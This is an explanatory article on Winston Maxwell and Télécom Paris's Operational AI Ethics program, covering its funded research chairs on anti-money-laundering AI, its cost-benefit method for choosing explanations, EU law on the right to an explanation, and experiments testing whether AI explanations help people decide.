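# Winston Maxwell and the Operational AI Ethics program at Télécom Paris

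## The program, its partners and Maxwell's part in it

Operational AI Ethics is a research and teaching program at Télécom Paris, an engineering school within the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Its members come from law, economics, sociology, philosophy, applied mathematics and computer science. They study uses of artificial intelligence in which a mistake can do serious harm, such as credit scoring, facial recognition or a bank's search for money launderers. Winston Maxwell, a law professor and former partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, helps coordinate the program.

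The word "operational" refers to applying principles to particular decisions. Few people object to fairness, transparency or human control, but these principles give an engineer little guidance on how to build a particular system. In *Operational AI Ethics*, Télécom Paris describes the work as getting "beyond the big principles" and into the rules and working conditions of particular industries, including finance, health, energy and transport. Maxwell makes the point about explainability, which means that a person can understand an AI system's workings or results. Regulators all want it, he says on the Télécom Paris team page, but the questions to answer are "for whom and why?" Similarly, a technical standard can fix how engineers measure bias in a facial recognition system, but only a judge can decide whether the remaining bias is illegal discrimination.

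### The launch and the research themes

The school announced the program on 23 April 2020. According to the launch notice, Télécom Paris' *Operational AI Ethics* (2020), the program brought together "part of the work" of four existing research chairs. In French schools, a research chair is a fixed-term research project led by named professors and funded by companies, foundations or public bodies. The four chairs covered extracting information from text (the NoRDF project), data science for industry, explainable AI for combating money laundering, and digital finance.

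The notice listed five themes for the program, each with a question. Four of them are still headings on the current site, where Télécom Paris' *About* page lists six research areas.

| Theme in 2020 | Question at the launch | Current heading |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | When does bias become unlawful discrimination? | Algorithmic bias and fairness |
| Explainability | What is the "right" level of explanation, given technical, legal and economic considerations? | Algorithmic explainability |
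| Liability | Who should pay for damage that an AI system causes, and what would give designers, operators and users a reason to limit future damage? | None |
| Governance and regulation | Which regulatory instruments offer the best trade-offs between innovation and safety? | Governance and regulation |
| AI and public interest | How can governments, and private bodies with a public mission, build public interest goals into their AI programs? | AI and public interest |
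| None | None | Robustness and safety |
| None | None | Charting AI and AI ethics |

The program seems to have removed the liability heading while reorganizing its themes rather than to drop the subject. Maxwell's profile at Télécom Paris still lists the five older themes, including liability, and he and a colleague lead research that partly covers liability in a newer laboratory with the bank BNP Paribas. The heading on charting AI corresponds to the work of sociotechnical researcher Tiphaine Viard, who studies which people and institutions shape AI and how the meanings of words such as "fairness" vary among them. In July 2024 the school announced that France's National Research Agency (ANR) would fund her project on the subject for three years.

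### What Maxwell does

Maxwell came to the school from private practice. He holds a law degree from Cornell, a doctorate in economics from Télécom Paris and a French habilitation in law, a senior research qualification. He obtained the habilitation in 2022 with a critical study of the demand for a "human in the loop". He co-led the global technology, media and telecoms practice at Hogan Lovells, according to the OECD's profile *Winston Maxwell*. He was also Google's principal outside counsel on data protection in France, according to Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas's announcement of a talk by him on the company's defense in several high-profile cases.

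Maxwell has been Director of Law and Technology Studies at Télécom Paris. A faculty chart from Télécom Paris (2024) also lists him as leading a research team on digital technologies, organization and society, in the economics and social sciences department headed by the economist David Bounie. The French Academy of Technologies elected him in December 2025. By June 2026 he had apparently become professor emeritus, the title he is given in Télécom Paris' *PhD defense Joshua Brand*.

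Sources differ on Maxwell's role in the program. The school's profile and the OECD's both describe him as coordinating it. Polytechnique Insights' *Winston Maxwell* describes him as co-directing it with Bounie, and Cairn.info's *Winston Maxwell*, which includes a 2025 article of his, also lists him as a co-director. The program's team page names a coordinating committee of three: Maxwell, Viard and Thomas Le Goff, an assistant professor of law. It lists Bounie among the faculty members. The arrangement probably changed and some profiles were not updated.

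Doctoral supervision is where his part is largest. The team page lists seven doctoral students, past and present, and he has had a hand in the doctoral supervision of six:

- Astrid Bertrand (2020–2024), with James Eagan, on whether explanations of AI decisions help the people who receive them.
- Xavier Vamparys (from 2020), with Maxwell alone.
- Mélanie Gornet (from 2021), with Florence d'Alché-Buc, on technical standards and European AI regulation. Télécom Paris' *PhD defense Mélanie Gornet* puts her defense in May 2025.
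- Alexandre Humain-Lescop (from 2021), with David Restrepo.
- Joshua Brand (from 2023), with the philosopher John Zerilli, on the moral grounds for explainability. His defense took place in June 2026.
- Alicia Bredenstein (from 2023), with Matthieu Labeau.

The remaining student on the list, Simon Delarue, works with Viard and Thomas Bonald. Maxwell and Bounie also co-supervise a doctoral student who is not on the team page, Dilia Olivo. According to her Télécom Paris profile, she is in the Digital Finance chair and her thesis project is on explainability in financial security.

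Maxwell leads the program's research on human control, meaning a person's ability to understand, correct or overrule an AI system's output. Viard leads the research on AI and society, and Le Goff the research on AI and the environment. Télécom Paris also puts Maxwell and Le Goff in charge of the regulatory theme of another chair, which focuses on protecting vehicles' on-board systems from cyberattacks.

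### Money laundering: the chair closest to the program

Several of the program's main studies concern anti-money laundering (AML), the checks banks must run to detect and report suspicious transactions. *XAI-4-AML Chair* (Carnot TSN, 2025) describes how these checks usually work. A bank maps the risks its customers present and draws up several hundred scenarios to match, each with its own rules. Software applies the rules and raises an alert when a transaction fits a scenario. For example, a cash deposit of 10,000 euros might trigger an alert if the customer's job does not involve handling large sums of cash. Bank staff then review the alert at several levels and either close it or report the case to Tracfin, the intelligence service of the French economy and finance ministry. If further checks confirm the suspicion, legal proceedings may follow.

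The process costs European banks 20 billion euros a year, and more than 90 percent of alerts are false positives, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence for anti-money laundering*, an ANR project summary that Bounie wrote. Estimates of the share of criminal money that the authorities recover are rough. Bounie cites a figure of 1 percent from the director of Europol, the EU police agency, while Carnot TSN gives 5 percent.

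Machine learning could find patterns that no rule covers, and some banks already use it to handle some of the alerts their rules generate. But a supervisor, an official who checks that banks obey financial rules, may ask a bank to show which scenario covers which risk. The bank can't do this with a model that looks for abnormal behavior, because such a model has no list of scenarios. Maxwell expects people to keep the final decision on reports to Tracfin in any case, because a report can have serious consequences for the customer and, in his view, leaving the decision to a machine would conflict with fundamental rights.

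David Cortés, then head of data and AI at the consultancy PwC, brought this problem to Télécom Paris. The resulting chair, XAI-4-AML, officially started in February 2020, with a grant of 600,000 euros from the ANR over 48 months. The list of its other partners varies by source. Bounie's summary names PwC, the AI software company Dataiku, the French start-up Bleckwen, which designs AI-based AML systems, and the ACPR, the French authority that oversees banks and insurers. Carnot TSN leaves out Bleckwen and adds the bank Crédit Agricole. Télécom Paris' own page, *Explainable AI for anti money laundering (XAI-4-AML)*, lists only PwC and the ANR. The lists may differ because partners joined and left over five years.

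The same sources differ on who headed the chair. The ANR's records list Bounie as coordinator, Carnot TSN lists Maxwell and Bounie as joint heads, and the school lists Bounie, Maxwell and the mathematician Stephan Clémençon as holders. Maxwell was therefore a co-holder and did not have sole control of the public grant.

PwC supplied the original question and its knowledge of bank compliance, while Bleckwen represented the makers of AML systems and Crédit Agricole their users. The ACPR's contribution is the best documented. With Télécom Paris it organized a series of online workshops, *Les Lundis de l'IA et de la Finance* ("AI and Finance Mondays"), for academics, regulators and financial institutions from several countries. The first four, held between November 2020 and May 2021, covered explainability, algorithmic fairness, data sharing, and regulation in Asia and Europe, and each drew between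 150 and 300 people. Institut Louis Bachelier's *Digital Finance Chair* (2024) records four more with the ACPR in 2023, on the human in the loop, auditable AI, large language models and sovereignty. The workshops let supervisors and banks discuss requirements that did not yet exist. In 2025 Maxwell said that the ACPR still could not define precisely what it wanted from AI, because the issue was too new.

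The chair was due to end in early 2025. That May, its partners were planning to renew it and perhaps add new financial companies, but there has been no public sign of a renewal since. Research on AI and money laundering has continued at the school through a separate laboratory with BNP Paribas.

### The other three chairs

A company that sponsors one of the chairs pays for that chair's research, which may have little to do with ethics. One example is the Digital Finance chair, where Maxwell is a researcher. Bounie and Marianne Verdier, an economist at Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas, lead it. Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas' *Télécom ParisTech, l'université Paris II Panthéon-Assas, l'Institut Louis Bachelier* (2019) announced the chair with two founding sponsors, the bank La Banque Postale and Groupement des Cartes Bancaires CB, the body responsible for France's domestic bank card system.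 CB supported research on digital payments, which Télécom Paris (2019) said included studies of how people change their means of payment.

By the 2024 report, the sponsors were CB, the national statistics office INSEE and the public financial institution Caisse des Dépôts. Most of the papers in that report concern payments, consumer spending and competition between banks, and Maxwell did not write or co-write any of them. The chair is connected to the program through a narrower part of its work, AI and financial security, which slides from Télécom Paris (2022) list as one of four research themes, alongside payments, financial inclusion and cryptocurrencies.

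The industrial chair has different sponsors. Télécom Paris' *Data Science & Artificial Intelligence for Digitalized Industry & Services* lists Airbus Defence & Space, Engie, Idemia, Safran and Valeo as supporters for a five-year term, with d'Alché-Buc as holder. Carnot TSN reports that about twenty professors and researchers work with these companies on problems such as scarce or mismatched data and making systems reliable enough for industry to adopt. Explainability is treated here as an engineering requirement, and d'Alché-Buc wants systems to be trained for it as well as for accuracy.

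NoRDF, led by the computer scientist Fabian Suchanek, tries to turn ordinary text into structured knowledge that includes causes, beliefs and negated statements as well as simple facts. Télécom Paris' *The NoRDF Project* lists a budget of 1.3 million euros over four years. The French Defense Innovation Agency and the ANR support the project, and the ANR contributes 441,720 euros, according to Suchanek's *Modeling and Extracting Complex Information from Natural Language Text*. Its partners Converteo, EDF, Groupe BPCE, the Gendarmerie nationale, Sereneo and Schlumberger supply money, experience and test cases. Maxwell's connection is a seminar on law, society and AI, which he convenes with Suchanek and two colleagues from other schools. The chair supports the seminar, according to Télécom Paris.

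### The laboratory with BNP Paribas

Télécom Paris and BNP Paribas launched a joint laboratory, FinAI-Lab, on 8 July 2025. It has a wider technical scope than the AML chair had. FinAI-Lab's *Signing ceremony and launch of the joint laboratory* sets out five areas:

- Continual learning, for models that must adapt to changing streams of data.
- Cybersecurity, including the detection of intrusions that ordinary tools miss.
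- Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, for financial data.
- Detection of fraud and money laundering, with alerts that the system can explain.
- Trustworthy AI, which cuts across the other four and covers explainability, fairness, liability and the fit between the EU AI Act and financial regulation.

Maxwell co-leads only the last, with Le Goff and with Martin Pailhes and Léa Déléris of BNP Paribas. The computer scientist Yanlei Diao, of École Polytechnique, is the academic lead for the money laundering research. FinAI-Lab's four directors are Albert Bifet, Déléris, Mariam Barry and Le Goff, but Maxwell presented the laboratory's first achievements with Barry to a BNP Paribas scientific council in November 2025.

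The laboratory has produced both machine learning papers and legal talks in 2026. FinAI-Lab reports three papers and a keynote at the AAAI conference in Singapore. One of the papers is about adapting language models without losing their ability to reason. The work on trustworthy AI this year has focused on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. At a seminar in May, Le Goff and the research engineer Nina Lasbleiz spoke on governing agents under EU law, and their colleague Azzedine Idir Ait Said spoke on trust between agents. Le Goff presented the work at Yonsei University in Seoul in June.

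In August he joined a panel at BNP Paribas' own AI summer school. According to Télécom Paris' *Agentic AI* (2026), the panel discussed how people who must approve every step fall prey to cognitive biases, and how it may therefore be better to save their attention for irreversible decisions. This is close to Maxwell's research on human control. Le Goff has become the more visible of the two in this work.

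### Whether company money steers the research

Company funding in this field has drawn objections. The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler argued in *Nature* in 2019 that companies should not keep the power to frame research on how their AI systems affect society. On this view, a sponsor can shape research without tampering with results, by influencing which questions researchers take up.

Some of the AML chair's history fits that description. A PwC executive proposed the subject. One of the chair's five published objectives was to reduce regulatory uncertainty so that banks would adopt more efficient AI, and Bounie's summary mentions removing explainability as a barrier to its adoption. Banks, consultants and software companies all stand to gain from that. Olivo worked on AML algorithms at La Banque Postale, a founding sponsor of the Digital Finance chair, before she began her doctoral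 research there on the same subject.

There is also evidence on the other side. A public agency put 600,000 euros into the AML chair, and one of the chair's partners was the authority that can punish banks for weak controls. An early paper from the chair, by Bertrand, Maxwell and Vamparys, was on whether AI-based AML systems violate European fundamental rights, an awkward question for anyone selling them. Bertrand's later experiments on whether explanations help people also gave sponsors little reassurance.

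The program acknowledges that its partners make the research possible, and its research and team pages identify people and projects in some detail. Those pages omit how much each company pays and whether a sponsor may choose a topic or review a paper before publication. Outsiders can check the published studies for bias but cannot tell which studies a sponsor declined to support.

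## How the program decides what explanation is needed

In March 2020, a month before Télécom Paris announced the program, nine of its researchers, including Maxwell, published a method for deciding what explanation an AI system needs. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) described the method in full. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) then summarized it in four pages and listed the explanations an organization can choose from.

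The method has three steps. An organization describes the context in which people will use the system, looks at which techniques could explain it, and then chooses the explanations whose benefits to society most exceed their costs. The choice covers both global and local explanations. A global explanation describes how the system works as a whole, like a car's user manual. A local explanation gives the reason for one particular result, such as a refused loan.

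### Step one: the context

Beaudouin and colleagues break the context into four factors:

- Audience: who receives the explanation, how much they already know and how much time they have.
- Impact: what harm the system could do, and how an explanation might help.
- Regulation: what the law requires and which fundamental rights are at stake.
- Operations: whether the system needs explanations to do its job, for example to pass a safety certification or win its users' trust.

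When a partly self-driving car fails to notice a cyclist, the driver needs to know only that the car hasn't seen the cyclist, so that she can brake. An engineer investigating a crash afterwards needs a detailed record of what every subsystem did.

How useful an explanation is depends largely on the potential harm. Finding out why a car crashed can settle who is responsible and prevent more crashes, while knowing why Netflix recommended a series matters very little.

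In Télécom Paris' announcement of the report, Maxwell says that companies want explanations mainly for operational reasons, which differ significantly from the legal ones. A manufacturer will look for the faults that make its product fail, but it has less reason to look for hidden discrimination, because that harms other people. Beaudouin and colleagues conclude that without regulation, companies would provide too little explanation.

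### Step two: the techniques

Many of the most accurate models are neural networks, whose internal parameters mean almost nothing to people. Most techniques for explaining them are post hoc, meaning a separate method approximates the model and produces the explanation afterward.

A standard example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and two colleagues introduced in 2016. LIME treats the model as a sealed box. It takes one case, makes many altered copies of it and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple model, such as a short weighted sum or a small decision tree, to those outputs. If f is the original model and g is the simple one, LIME looks for the g that minimizes:

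L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

π gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original case. L measures how far g's outputs are from f's on those copies, and Ω is a penalty that grows with g's complexity, such as the number of features it uses. Minimizing both keeps g close to f around this one case and short enough for a person to read.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's model gives a cash deposit of 10,000 euros a suspicion score of 0.9. The score drops to 0.3 when LIME lowers the amount to 1,000 euros, and to 0.4 when it changes the customer's job from teacher to restaurant owner. Changing the account age makes almost no difference. The simple model will give large weights to the amount and the job and leave out account age, so the bank's analyst will see the amount and the job as the reasons for the alert.

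This explanation may not match what the model does. Beaudouin and colleagues call methods of this type an "educated guess" about the inside of the box. One problem is that g usually works from a simplified description of the case. If the bank's model reacts to the deposit because it breaks a pattern in the customer's earlier transfers, and the description omits those transfers, the explanation will attribute the reaction to the amount alone. Kernel SHAP, a 2017 refinement, still approximates the model from outside, but it adds conditions that single out one best g. Its weights are closely related to a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players.

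Saliency maps, which researchers use mostly for images, use the network's internal workings. They measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, usually by computing a gradient, and highlight the pixels with the largest effect. A map can expose a bad shortcut, as when a classifier identifies wolves by the snow in the background. But it shows only which pixels affect the output, so a person still has to work out how the model used them. Some researchers have questioned whether the maps are reliable at all.

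Designers can avoid some of these problems by building models that people can understand. They can change the training goal to favor models that simple explanations fit well. They can also change the model's structure so that the final prediction is a weighted combination of understandable features. A third option is to combine machine learning with written rules. In one design proposed for air combat, the system learns to choose from a dictionary of approved rules, so it can never act outside it. Beaudouin and colleagues expected such hybrids to ease the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which they thought existed largely because designers had pursued accuracy alone.

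The survey is less useful for explaining large language models. Most of its methods explain a single output, such as a score or a category, and it described models that turn one sequence into another as much harder to explain by altering the input. If a bank uses a language model only to label alerts "suspicious" or "not suspicious", LIME can still test which words in the file change the label. If the model writes a two-page report on the customer, g has no single number to approximate. The survey also did not consider that a language model can write out reasons for its answer. Those reasons are output from the same model, and may not describe how it arrived at the answer. In 2025 Carnot TSN still described AI models as generally working like black boxes, and reported that Pavlo Mozharovskyi, one of the survey's nine co-authors, was working on ways to explain them.

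### Step three: benefits and costs

The final step is to decide what each audience will see. For a global explanation, Beaudouin and colleagues list a user's manual, the source code, information about the training data, the goal the system was trained to achieve, and warnings about known biases. For a local explanation, the organization might show the main factors and their weights, let users open further layers of detail, or give them access to a log of the decision.

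Another option is a counterfactual, which describes the smallest change that would have produced a better result for the person. Counterfactuals help most when the person can act on them. A loan applicant can act on learning that a higher income would have been enough, but not on learning that living in another country would have been. Counterfactuals that a person can't act on can still reveal discrimination, as when someone asks, "What would happen if I were male?"

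The benefits depend on the context from step one. The costs fall into seven categories:

- Design. No single explanation tool suits every system or country. For example, France demands more detail about government algorithms than many other countries do, so a supplier may have to build a separate explanation function for the French market.
- Lost accuracy. A bank might keep a weaker model because it can explain it, and miss money launderers that an opaque model would have caught.
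- Logs. Recording every decision takes a lot of storage. One proposed "black box" for self-driving cars could hold only the last three hours of driving. Logs also conflict with privacy law, which generally requires organizations to delete personal data as soon as they can.
- Trade secrets. A software company that must publish its source code may lose its advantage over competitors, and small companies may suffer most.
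- Security and other policy goals. Criminals who know how a bank detects money laundering can avoid detection, just as web publishers who know how a search engine ranks pages can push their own pages up.
- Less freedom in later decisions. A lender that tells one applicant "we refused you because you changed jobs twice this year" will find it hard to accept the next applicant who has done the same, even if there is a good reason to.
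- Slower innovation. If engineers must add explainability to a product's specifications, the product may reach the market later.

Beaudouin and colleagues define the ideal explanation as the one that maximizes total social benefits minus total social costs. Their summary also gives a looser condition, that the benefits should exceed the costs. A 40-page manual might meet the looser condition and still have a smaller net benefit than a two-page one.

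### One deposit, three explanations

The 10,000 euro deposit shows how the steps fit together. The deposit and the reason for the alert come from Maxwell's example in Carnot TSN's article. Two other points come from the same article. The ACPR wants new systems to be shown to work, and too much explanation may lead to over-reliance, where an analyst follows a system's advice when it is wrong. The need to keep detection methods from criminals comes from the 2020 report. Everything else in the table is illustrative.

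| | Bank's analyst | Supervisor | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Close the alert or pass it on, often within minutes | Check that the system covers the bank's risks and works | Understand a decision, such as a blocked account, and contest it if it is wrong |
| Possible harm | A missed launderer, or a report to Tracfin on an innocent person | Weak controls across the whole bank | Loss of access to money, or unfair suspicion |
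| Main cost of explaining | Slower reviews and over-reliance | Staff time and stored logs | Criminals learn how to avoid alerts |
| Technique | LIME or a similar method, or a model with readable rules | Tests on past cases, and documents from the design stage | None beyond what the bank already has |
| Explanation chosen | Local: the amount and the job, beside the customer's usual deposits | Global: a manual, test results and known weaknesses, with logs for a sample of alerts | Global: a general notice that software monitors transactions and what data it uses |

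The risk of giving an explanation depends on who receives it. Telling a customer "The amount and your job triggered the alert" would help an honest teacher who had just sold a car, but it would also teach a launderer to deposit less at a time or to claim a job in a restaurant. The bank can give the supervisor far more detail at little risk, because supervisors don't pass it on to launderers. The bank therefore has a reason to give the customer the least information, although the customer may have the most to lose from a mistake.

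In *Identifying the 'right' level of explainability*, Maxwell and Bertrand describe the ACPR's own scale, which has four levels: observation (what does the system do?), justification (why this result?), approximation (how does it reach its results?) and replication (does it work well?). In the deposit case, the analyst would need roughly justification and the supervisor would need approximation or replication, while the bank would offer the customer little more than observation.

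### Objections to weighing costs and benefits

The method calls for subtracting costs from benefits, but nobody can carry out that calculation. Beaudouin and colleagues accept that many costs and benefits are hard to quantify, and suggest scoring them low, medium or high. They give no rule for adding two medium costs to a low one, or for comparing the total with a high benefit.

Two analysts could therefore agree on all the facts about the deposit and still disagree about how long to keep the log of the alert. One might score the privacy cost as high because the log links an innocent customer to a suspected crime, while the other might score it as medium because few employees can open the log. According to the report, a scored list at least puts each benefit beside the corresponding costs, where people can see the trade-off and argue about it. That is an advantage, but the method organizes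 a judgment and cannot prove that a particular level of explanation is right. It also matters who does the scoring, since the operator of a system bears many of the costs and receives few of the benefits. For risky systems, the co-authors would have an independent body review the operator's assessment.

Lost accuracy may be the easiest cost to overestimate. Beaudouin and colleagues cite an estimate that criminal transfers amount to 1 to 2 percent of world GDP. Since the authorities recover so little of that money, even a small improvement would be worth a great deal. A rule that kept banks from using the best model could therefore be very expensive, but only if the opaque model catches more criminals. The evidence that explainability is holding banks back comes from the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms. A bank should compare the opaque model with an explainable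 one on its own data before it counts this cost.

Another objection is that some people have a right to an explanation whatever it costs. In 2017 a federal court in Texas considered an algorithm that Houston's school district used to score its teachers. The court found that the teachers could not exercise their right to due process without access to the equations, source code and assumptions behind the scores, because they could not otherwise check for errors. As the report describes it, the court based its ruling on what the teachers needed to contest their scores, not on the cost of disclosure.

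The co-authors mainly reply that weighing costs and benefits fills the gaps the law leaves. If a law requires an explanation, the organization must give one, and the weighing settles only its form and detail. Where rights conflict, the co-authors point to Europe's proportionality test. Under this test, a measure that limits a fundamental right must be lawful, suited to its aim, necessary and not excessive. Logs, for example, support the right to an explanation but interfere with privacy. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecom operators keep traffic data for up to two years, because the interference was disproportionate.

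This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because Beaudouin and colleagues also hold that laws generally require explanations when the collective benefits exceed the costs, which makes the right itself depend on a cost-benefit judgment. Maxwell and Bertrand later offered a different basis, human dignity, and quoted the legal scholar Emily Berman's argument that people deserve reasons because they are open to argument and persuasion. If dignity is the basis, a person may deserve reasons for a minor decision as well as a major one, and matching the amount of explanation to the potential harm will sometimes give people too little.

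### How the law has changed since 2020

The report found that governments had the strictest legal duties to explain their decisions. French law requires public bodies to disclose, on request, the data behind an algorithmic decision about a person and the parameters and weights they applied in that person's case. Private companies had no general duty to explain. A grocery store, for instance, does not have to say why it stopped selling a brand of potato chips. Duties arose mainly where a company had market power or people depended on it. Online platforms in the EU had to describe the main parameters of their rankings, and American banks had to give the principal reasons for refusing a loan.

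The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was the main European law on automated decisions about individuals. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but in 2020 it was unclear how much information this required. The passage on explaining a particular decision is in a recital, part of the law's preamble.

The EU Court of Justice has since given a clearer answer. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their data it used, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score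 workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or a court, which balances the interests. Trade secrets can therefore still count against giving an explanation, but the company can no longer decide alone that they outweigh it.

The bank's customer might not benefit from this ruling, because the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing, and an analyst reviews the alert. However, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. A customer could argue that the same applies to a bank whose analysts nearly always follow the software, but this would extend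 a ruling about credit scores to a different setting.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives people a separate right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that uses the system must provide the explanation. The right is wider than the GDPR's in that it also covers decisions a human makes on the basis of the system's output.

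The right is also narrower because it applies only to high-risk AI systems, which face stricter duties under the Act. It covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but no others, and does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. A contributor to AlgoSoc argues that, with these limits, it may add little in practice to the GDPR.

Most duties on high-risk systems have not started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

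*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provisions that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is one of them, so on paper the right to an explanation already exists. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed. An organization could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can use the right before then.

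Even after that date, the customer in the deposit example could rely on Article 86 only if Annex III covers the bank's monitoring system and no other law restricts the explanation. Anti-money laundering law restricts it by forbidding a bank from telling customers that it has reported them to Tracfin.

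## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

The program's method weighs an explanation's benefits against its costs, so it depends on explanations helping their recipients. Astrid Bertrand tested this in her doctoral research, with Maxwell and computer scientist James Eagan among her co-authors. Her studies suggest that explanations often don't help ordinary customers and can make them too trusting, while the officials who inspect banks need a different kind of explanation.

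### Biases that explanations reduce or worsen

Bertrand and her co-authors began by reviewing earlier research on cognitive biases, which are habits of thought that can lead people to misjudge things. One example is automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends. Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022), in *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, started with 285 papers and selected 37 that revealed such biases in people's use of explainable AI, or XAI. They found 53 biases, according to a summary with the same title by Brand (2023), and four ways in which biases and explanations interact:

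- Biases affect how researchers design explanations. People treat explaining as a social activity, so they tend to prefer tools they can interact with.
- Biases distort tests of explanations. Participants' tastes and prior knowledge affect how they rate a tool, and they may not notice when something on the screen changes.
- Explanations can reduce some biases. For example, they can lower exaggerated expectations that people have of an algorithm before using it.
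- Explanations can make other biases worse. Checking an explanation takes effort, and people may trust the system to avoid that effort, which leads to over-reliance.

The review doesn't establish how common or strong each bias is. Its co-authors preferred to call many of them "heuristics", because a mental shortcut can be harmless or even useful.

Explanations that people can interact with might hold their attention better. Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023), in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, reviewed 48 studies that tested interactive explanations on human users. Selective explanations let users choose what to see, mutable ones let them change something and watch the effect, and dialogic ones work like a conversation. Users found interactive explanations more useful and performed better with the AI system, but took longer. The results conflicted on whether interaction makes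 people overconfident, one of the questions Bertrand's own experiment would test.

### The Robex experiment

French life insurance is largely a way to save. Clients can put money into a "euro fund", which protects their capital but has limited returns, or into riskier investments. A robo-adviser is software that recommends a mix online. French law requires sellers to explain why a contract suits the client's needs. *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell, 2023) studied whether such explanations help clients decide.

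They first asked non-expert users and consumer protection regulators what they needed from an explanation. Users mainly wanted something they could understand, and lack of financial knowledge was an obstacle, according to slides by Bertrand (2023), *Quel degré de contrôle*. Regulators focused more on risk and thought the tools were already too complex even for the intermediaries who sell the contracts.

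The team then built Robex, a simplified robo-adviser, and tested it on 256 paid participants from an online panel. Half received a suitable recommendation and half a deliberately unsuitable one. Within each half, the participants were in four groups of 32:

- No explanation.
- A fixed chart linking the client's characteristics to the recommendation.
- A similar chart that the client could manipulate.
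- A conversational explanation, with more text.

Every group also saw descriptions and definitions with the recommendation. The experiment therefore tested whether it helps to tell clients how their characteristics led to the recommendation, not whether information helps in general.

Carnot TSN wrote about these same 256 people in 2025. Only 64 of them had the conversational version, although the article describes them all as volunteers who had talked with a chatbot.

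Participants had to say whether the proposal seemed right for their situation. Relying on Robex appropriately meant accepting a suitable proposal and rejecting an unsuitable one. To measure understanding, the researchers asked what share of the proposal was in euro funds, how risky it was on a scale of 1 to 5, and what distinguishes a euro fund. Three more questions tested whether participants understood the reasons for the proposal, for example which of their characteristics had mattered most. Participants also rated their trust in Robex, their mental effort and their engagement.

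The explanations did not improve understanding or appropriate reliance. Conversational explanations increased trust in the recommendations, sometimes to the user's detriment. People who received an unsuitable proposal understood it less well than those who received a suitable one, but they did not necessarily reject it. Bertrand suggested that people might trust the conversational version because the format is familiar or because they treat the software as a person.

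The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 32 people in each group, a standard two-group comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50 percent to about 83 percent, and will often miss a smaller one. The participants were also using a simplified adviser in a study, not investing their savings.

### Larger tests on investors and borrowers

A later trial involved real savings in the same type of product. For *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (2026), Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi worked with a leading French robo-adviser that gives each customer a risk score from 2 to 10 and recommends a matching portfolio. A customer who scores 2 is advised to put 70 percent in euro funds, and one who scores 10 is advised to put everything in stocks. The researchers randomly assigned customers to see either the usual page or the same page with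 a bar chart of the factors behind the score.

Customers signed 4,645 contracts over 105 days. They accepted the recommended score in 55.26 percent of contracts with the chart and 54.63 percent without it. If the contracts are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about −2 to +3.5 percentage points, so any effect on acceptance was probably small. Device type was a better predictor, with the odds of accepting about 37 percent higher on a phone than on a computer. Most customers who changed their score chose more risk, and many may have made up their minds before they saw the recommendation.

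The trial provides less evidence about whether the chart helped people choose well. It included no deliberately unsuitable recommendations, so a customer who accepted the advice may have relied on the software wisely or too much. The chart was also less personal than Robex's explanations, because it showed averages for everyone with the same score. The researchers could analyze only signed contracts, so they would have missed any effect on customers who gave up before signing.

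Britain's Financial Conduct Authority tested something closer to appropriate reliance. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five imaginary credit decisions, three of which were wrong, and paid them for correct answers. One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, but not how it used them. Another saw only the factors the algorithm considered and how much each mattered. Two more groups saw a combination of these, and one of the two also saw the exact decision rule.

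| Share of participants (rounded) | All available data | Factors considered | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, all five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Spotted a refusal due to wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Spotted a refusal due to reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Spotted a refusal that ignored relevant factors | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
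| Confident they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

People who saw how the algorithm worked were more confident but, on average, less accurate than those who didn't. They did at least as well when the error was in the data, because they could check the explanation against the applicant's profile, which lacked a debt collection account that the explanation listed. The other errors were in the algorithm's logic. In one case, it refused an applicant with earnings of £180,000 solely because of debt collection accounts. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the logic may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense. They also suggest that extra information may make errors harder to find.

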